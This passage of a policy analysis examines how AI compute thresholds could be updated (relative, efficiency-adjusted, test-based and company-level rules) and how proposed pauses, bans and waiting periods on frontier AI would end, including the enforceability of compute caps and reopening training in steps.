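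The study's summary recommends the half-yearly reviews to keep the threshold up to date, while its chapter on setting the threshold leans towards continuous assessment by a standing body. Permanent staff would build up expertise and could react to a sudden breakthrough without waiting for the next review. But companies would have less certainty, because the threshold could move at any time. To reduce that problem, the study suggests minimum intervals between changes and published, non-binding forecasts of the threshold. Since a large training run takes two to six months, a developer could use the forecasts to plan its next run or two.

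An authority could combine the two by having permanent staff collect the evidence and requiring them to publish a decision, with reasons, on fixed dates. Without deadlines, a standing body can put off an awkward decision for years. But reviews twice a year would be too frequent for current EU law. After the Commission adopts a new threshold, Parliament and the Council have three to six months to object, so officials could be starting a second review before the first change took effect. They would have to base each new threshold on a forecast, as American officials did with supercomputer limits.

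Companies could exploit the way the study counts compute. If a developer merges several trained models into one, the study would normally count only the largest. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, a company could merge ten models trained with 9×10^25 FLOPs each and stay below it. The study acknowledged this risk but found no evidence that the practice would become common. It said regulators might have to count all the parts if it did.

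### Where each rule would put the threshold in 2026

The table starts from 10^25 FLOPs in 2023 and applies each numerical rule for three years. The largest training run in 2023 was GPT-4's, at 2.1×10^25 FLOPs, and the largest known run now is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26. The other examples are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 4×10^25, GPT-5 at roughly 10^26, and DeepSeek's R1, whose base model took about 3×10^24.

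| Rule | Threshold in 2026 | Known models above it | Effect on particular models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the number alone | 10^25 | 33 by mid-2025 | Covers GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, misses R1 |
| Joint Research Centre | 10^26 | 3 by mid-2025 | Releases GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, with GPT-5 on the line |
| One-tenth of the largest known run | 5×10^25 | At least 4, counting GPT-5 | Releases GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, keeps GPT-5 |
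| The same share of the largest run as in 2023 | 2.4×10^26 | 2 | Keeps only Grok 3 and Grok 4 |
| Fivefold increase every year, the growth trend | 1.25×10^27 | None | Releases every known model |
| Threefold cut every year for efficiency | 3.7×10^23 | Possibly hundreds | Adds R1 |
| Tenfold cut every year for efficiency | 10^22 | More than 324 | Adds R1 and hundreds of smaller models |

The highest threshold these rules produce is 125,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the choice between tracking the most advanced models and tracking a fixed level of capability, but some of it comes from poor measurement. Two of the rules that track the most advanced models differ fivefold because growth in the largest known training runs has slowed. A regulator who relied on the growth trend would have exempted every known model while believing that the law still covered the most advanced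 ones.

### Following the largest run

A relative threshold rises automatically whenever someone trains a larger model. The Joint Research Centre study gives the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. Relative thresholds fit the EU's definition of systemic risk, which compares each model with the most advanced ones, and keep the number of covered models roughly manageable.

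Companies could also easily manipulate the threshold. If one announced a training run of 5×10^27 FLOPs, the threshold would jump to 5×10^26, and no model on the public list would remain above it. The study warns about this kind of strategic disclosure. If the leading companies instead stopped publishing their totals, the threshold would stay low for everyone. EU officials receive the totals in confidence, but if they used those figures to set the threshold, other companies could not predict its next change.

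A more stable version would set the threshold at the fifteenth-largest model of the past year instead of the largest. One announcement could then move the threshold by only one place in the ranking, and the law would always cover about 15 models, which suits a regulator with a fixed staff. Developers starting a training run still couldn't be sure whether the model would end up above the threshold. More seriously, a model could fall outside supervision without becoming any safer. Every relative rule shares this weakness with the EU's definition.

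### Following efficiency

An efficiency-adjusted threshold falls over time so that it keeps covering the same level of capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a filter that needs a way to be updated, and cites research finding that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Barnett puts the yearly factor between 3 and 60. At 60, the threshold would have fallen in three years to 4.6×10^19 FLOPs, which a single A100 chip could perform in under two days.

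If the law fixed the rate in advance, this rule would give companies more certainty than any other, because a developer could look up the 2029 threshold today. It would be hardest for the regulator, because the number of covered models would rise into the hundreds and many of them would be years old. The Joint Research Centre study mentions one remedy, which is to add a condition on when a model was built so that a falling threshold would not bring in old models. That would limit the regulator's workload, but it would also exempt old models that somebody could still improve or misuse.

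If nobody acts, the threshold keeps falling, which is the opposite of the default in the supercomputer law and protects better against government inattention. But if the drafters made it fall too fast, university laboratories could face the same duties as a large AI company, and someone would have to persuade the legislature to stop the formula. The formula would also leave out societal adaptation, the main reason for raising the threshold.

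A regulator could adjust each model's compute total for efficiency instead of moving the threshold. If a company's method were five times as efficient as the standard one, 2×10^25 FLOPs would count as 10^26. The company would then have an incentive to understate its efficiency, which would be hard to check because its methods are trade secrets. Two suggestions in the Joint Research Centre study would help. Regulators could investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They could also fund their own experiments, removing one improvement at a time to measure its effect, although such experiments are very expensive at the largest scale.

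### Letting tests decide

Heim and Koessler would exempt a large model from extra duties if tests showed it was harmless, so the company would not have to wait for the threshold to change. The evidence would always come from a finished model, whereas evidence in an EU rebuttal may come from an unfinished one.

Tests work better for finding a danger than for ruling one out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests for dangerous capabilities can't detect risks nobody has thought of, but it would still use broad tests of ability to reset a compute limit. If a model reached a given score with less compute than any model before it, a panel would lower the limit, with a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is sensible because a model that does poorly across a wide range of tests probably can't do much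 that is dangerous, while a strong model that shows no sign of a few specific dangers might still have others.

A developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so it has little reason to try hard to bring them out. Independent testers would reduce this problem if they had enough access and time. A release from restrictions should also end when the developer changes the model substantially. Otherwise the developer could obtain the release first and add the dangerous capability afterwards.

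The effect of a testing requirement depends heavily on what happens if the testers are late. OpenAI proposed a federal testing scheme in 2026 under which a model could go on sale if testing missed its deadline, and the evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). An understaffed agency would then let models go on sale without anyone deciding that they were safe. If models instead had to wait until testing was finished, a staff shortage would amount to an unannounced ban. A reasonable compromise would be a deadline that officials could extend only a limited number of times, and only by publishing a reason.

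### Regulating the developer

Regulators could also avoid moving the threshold by regulating the company. Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for rules that apply to large AI developers as organisations, with a trigger such as spending on AI research. California and New York already do part of this through their $500 million revenue test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes company-wide risk reports and independent evaluators.

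A company-level rule avoids some questions that the Joint Research Centre study found hard to answer, such as when a modified model counts as a new one. It also covers models that a compute threshold misses, including small models distilled from larger ones and models a company uses only internally. Companies can plan for it easily because revenue and spending change more slowly than training methods. A regulator would supervise perhaps ten companies instead of hundreds of models.

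The rule would miss a newcomer that trained a dangerous model cheaply. It would also need to count subsidiaries and partners, or a company could avoid it by moving its research into a separate firm, much as listed companies have bought chips through affiliates. A fixed dollar threshold would also become outdated as the AI business grows, because more developers will pass $500 million without their models becoming any more dangerous.

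Under a company-level rule, a company that shrinks would also no longer be covered, but one that grows would be, however exemplary its conduct. That is tolerable for duties such as reporting, which are a small burden on a large firm. It would be harder to justify for a limit on what the company may build, because there needs to be a way to lift such a limit based on evidence about a particular model.

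### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on technology policy at Georgetown University, offered a different reason to let restrictions end. In 2025 she used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a developer first reaches a capability and when that capability becomes widely available. She argued that stopping the spread permanently is unrealistic, so governments should use the buffer to prepare. A restriction based on this idea would protect or lengthen the buffer while defenders worked, and would then lapse.

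Simple arithmetic shows how long a buffer might last. If a capability first took F FLOPs, and a less wealthy group can afford B, the group will reach it after

t = ln(F / B) / ln(g)

years, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. Suppose F is 10^26 and B is 10^24. With g at 3 the buffer lasts 4.2 years, with g at 10 it lasts two years, and at the top of Barnett's range, 60, it lasts just over one. Actual buffers are often shorter, such as the six to seven months in hacking, because groups don't have to train a model that somebody else has published.

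A single buffer period for all risks makes little sense, because six months is long enough to patch a widely used program but too short to stockpile a vaccine. Even for software, defenders do not always use the time well, as the slow repairs during Anthropic's Project Glasswing showed. A restriction that expires on a set date does not push hospitals to update their systems. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) pairs duties on developers with public investment in resilience, and without some such spending a buffer only postpones the risk.

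One objection is that the restriction would end even if defences weren't ready. Toner's supporters can reply that by then it would be stopping very little, since attackers could get the capability elsewhere. This supports ending the restriction, but it is a weak argument for fixing the date in advance. The spread of a capability is easier to observe than the state of society's defences, so a government could instead end the restriction when an equivalent model became downloadable, as the AI Diffusion Rule's trigger was meant to do for model weights. Until then, it would publish what defenders still had to finish.

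A rule that lifts restrictions on a closed model once an open model comes close to matching it would be fairly easy to plan for and would cost the regulator little. But a company that disliked a restriction on its closed model could end it by releasing a slightly weaker open one, so releases by the restricted company and its partners should not count.

### How the proposed pauses would end

Pauses and bans stop some kinds of development, so the condition for ending them matters more than the condition for ending a reporting duty. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Most later proposals would end a pause when a condition is met rather than after a fixed period.

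| Proposal | What would end it | Who would certify that | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody named | The ban stays |
| Treaty with compute caps | No test in Barnett's outline | Presumably the member states | The cap stays, but gets harder to enforce |
| Data centre moratorium bill, March 2026 | A law protecting the public from the dangers of AI | Congress | The moratorium stays |
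| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause on advanced AI | A new agency with rules and model reviews | In practice, the agency | The pause stays |
| The same Act, ban on superintelligence | Nothing | Nobody | The ban stays |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | 60 to 90 days pass | Nobody needs to | The model becomes available for AI research |

The October 2025 statement, whose supporters include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium* quotes its two conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A short public appeal can reasonably leave out the details, but any law based on it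 would have to specify who decides whether scientists agree.

Barnett describes a regime based on a 2025 treaty draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute, move AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would weaken the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar "Compute Pause Button", which they call temporary. They describe changing its limit in response to efficiency gains, which would only lower it.

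Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain why such proposals use compute. Ideally, they write, states would allow a project once an international body had approved its safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe. They used a compute cap as a stand-in because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough. This implies that a cap could be lifted once people know how to write and judge a convincing safety case, so a treaty wouldn't need to predict the year.

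A bill that Senator Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The condition adds little, since Congress can end its own moratorium at any time by passing a law. It could also cause a dispute if Congress passed a modest AI law and builders argued in court that the moratorium had ended.

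The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before release, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the present Congress, which ends in January.

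In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and the benefits are large. The plan would instead make a company wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. According to the terms quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The government could also block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

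### Conditions that nobody could meet

Critics of the October 2025 statement could argue that its first condition is impossible to meet. Scientists can't agree that a system is safe if nobody may build one to study, and the researchers whose agreement is needed have been arguing about it for years. If "broad consensus" lets a determined minority hold out, the prohibition is effectively permanent. Public support is also hard to establish, because opinion polls can change in a month.

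One reply is that a ban should never end if nobody can show that superintelligence would be safe, and that the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill makes this explicit. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus opposes a permanent, unilateral ban but would consider a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and about how to make AI systems do what their makers intend (alignment).

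A stronger reply is that AI developers could gather evidence from models below the cap. The recombinant DNA biologists resumed their safer experiments first, and what they learned supported relaxing the rules. But the analogy is imperfect, since a weak model's good behavior may be little evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland proposes pausing now, trying hard to negotiate, and resuming as slowly as possible if China is determined to race anyway. In that case the pause would end because China had refused to join, regardless of the state of safety research.

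Definitions can also make a condition impossible to meet. The Sanders and Casar summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, models already in use have the traits the bill would ban. If so, the permanent ban would also cover models meant to be paused only temporarily. The new agency could finish its rules and still be unable to approve a leading model, whose developers would risk up to 20 years in prison. A narrower definition would fix that but lead to another argument about where to draw the line.

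A law could require a panel to decide whether there is scientific consensus, and leave public support to a vote of the legislature. The panel would have a fixed membership and a published voting rule, such as three-quarters in favour. The judgment would be no easier, but somebody would have to make it and explain it. Most of the panel's members would come from the field the ban restricts, like the scientists who relaxed the DNA rules, so it would also need some members from outside that field.

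### Conditions that are too easy to meet

The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends when an agency has written rules. An administration that wanted to end the pause could formally meet this condition within months by appointing a sympathetic agency head and publishing thin rules. One that wanted the pause to continue could leave the agency without a head. Neither choice would depend on what AI systems could do. The bill's sponsors can fairly answer that each advanced system would still need the agency's approval after the pause. The quality of those reviews therefore matters more than when they begin.

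A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September sets a harder test, at least in its wording. It asks AI companies to negotiate a shared framework, open to third-party verification, for pacing development until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. But there is no common unit for comparing the two kinds of progress, so a company could claim success by counting its published safety papers, and a sceptic could dispute that claim by citing any new incident.

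Amodei's condition is the easiest to satisfy, because it only requires time to pass. This is an odd change from the September essay. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), that essay described pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming that this had been done. The November plan still includes evaluators, but the waiting period ends after a set time.

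Critics have calculated that the wait would delay AI progress only briefly. Lifland estimates from his model that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one on hold. In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". The two calculations rely on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

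Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait on its own models, and by the same calculations the effect would be about a month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. If there were six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous system, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days.

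Lifland, though a critic, welcomes the waiting period as a first step and thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice. The wait may be valuable mainly because sixty days would give embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. If they found something alarming, the agency could extend the wait or the government could block the model. But officials would need evidence and would have to act before the deadline, against a company with billions of dollars at stake. A wait that continued until the evaluators signed off would put the burden on the company, but it would let slow evaluators hold up a harmless model.

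The wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies could also avoid it by improving their models in small steps. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait would cover every improvement. A legal version would need to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait, so that small improvements added up.

### A cap that wears out

A compute cap ends in practice when nobody can enforce it, though no treaty mentions this. As methods improve, states would have to keep lowering the cap to prevent the same capability, and smaller violations are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden data centres would fail first, while monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips would hold up better.

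Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss anything smaller. Each H100 does close to 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves 20 to 60 per cent of that. At 40 per cent, 10,000 chips would complete 10^25 FLOPs in about a month. A government could therefore break a cap much lower than 10^25 FLOPs in a building that satellites might overlook. Other evidence, such as sales records and whistleblowers, would help, but Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them.

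How long a compute cap stays effective depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOPs to train today, it will take 10^25 in about two years if efficiency triples each year, or in one year if it rises tenfold. The research restrictions in Barnett's outline would slow these gains and make the cap last longer, but they are also the hardest part to verify. Scher and Thiergart add that most methods for checking compliance need years of development before anyone can use them.

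A condition for ending a pause is of no use if it takes twenty years to meet and the cap fails after five, so states would need to use the time to build defences and understand the technology, not just wait. The possibility that the cap will fail is also a reason not to end a pause early on the assumption that states could restore it later. Barnett notes that once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy is gone.

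### Ending a pause in steps

Lifting a pause all at once could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose governments stopped all large training runs for three years while research on methods continued, and training efficiency tripled every year. A model then trained with 10^26 FLOPs would be as capable as one trained with 27 times as much compute (2.7×10^27 FLOPs) using the old methods, and researchers would have no intermediate models to study.

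States could instead reopen training at a lower limit of 3.7×10^24 FLOPs (10^26 divided by 27), enough to produce a model about as capable as the last one before the pause. They could then triple the limit each time independent testers examined the new models and found nothing that existing safeguards couldn't handle, returning to 10^26 after three increases. Each decision would be smaller than a single vote on whether AI was safe, and the evidence from one step would inform the next.

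The plan would work only if the steps were smaller than the gap between a safe model and a catastrophic one, and nobody knows how wide that gap is. Companies would also press for the next step as soon as they had bought the chips for it. But a panel that had to approve a tripling could refuse without claiming that the next model would be a disaster, and that refusal would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban.
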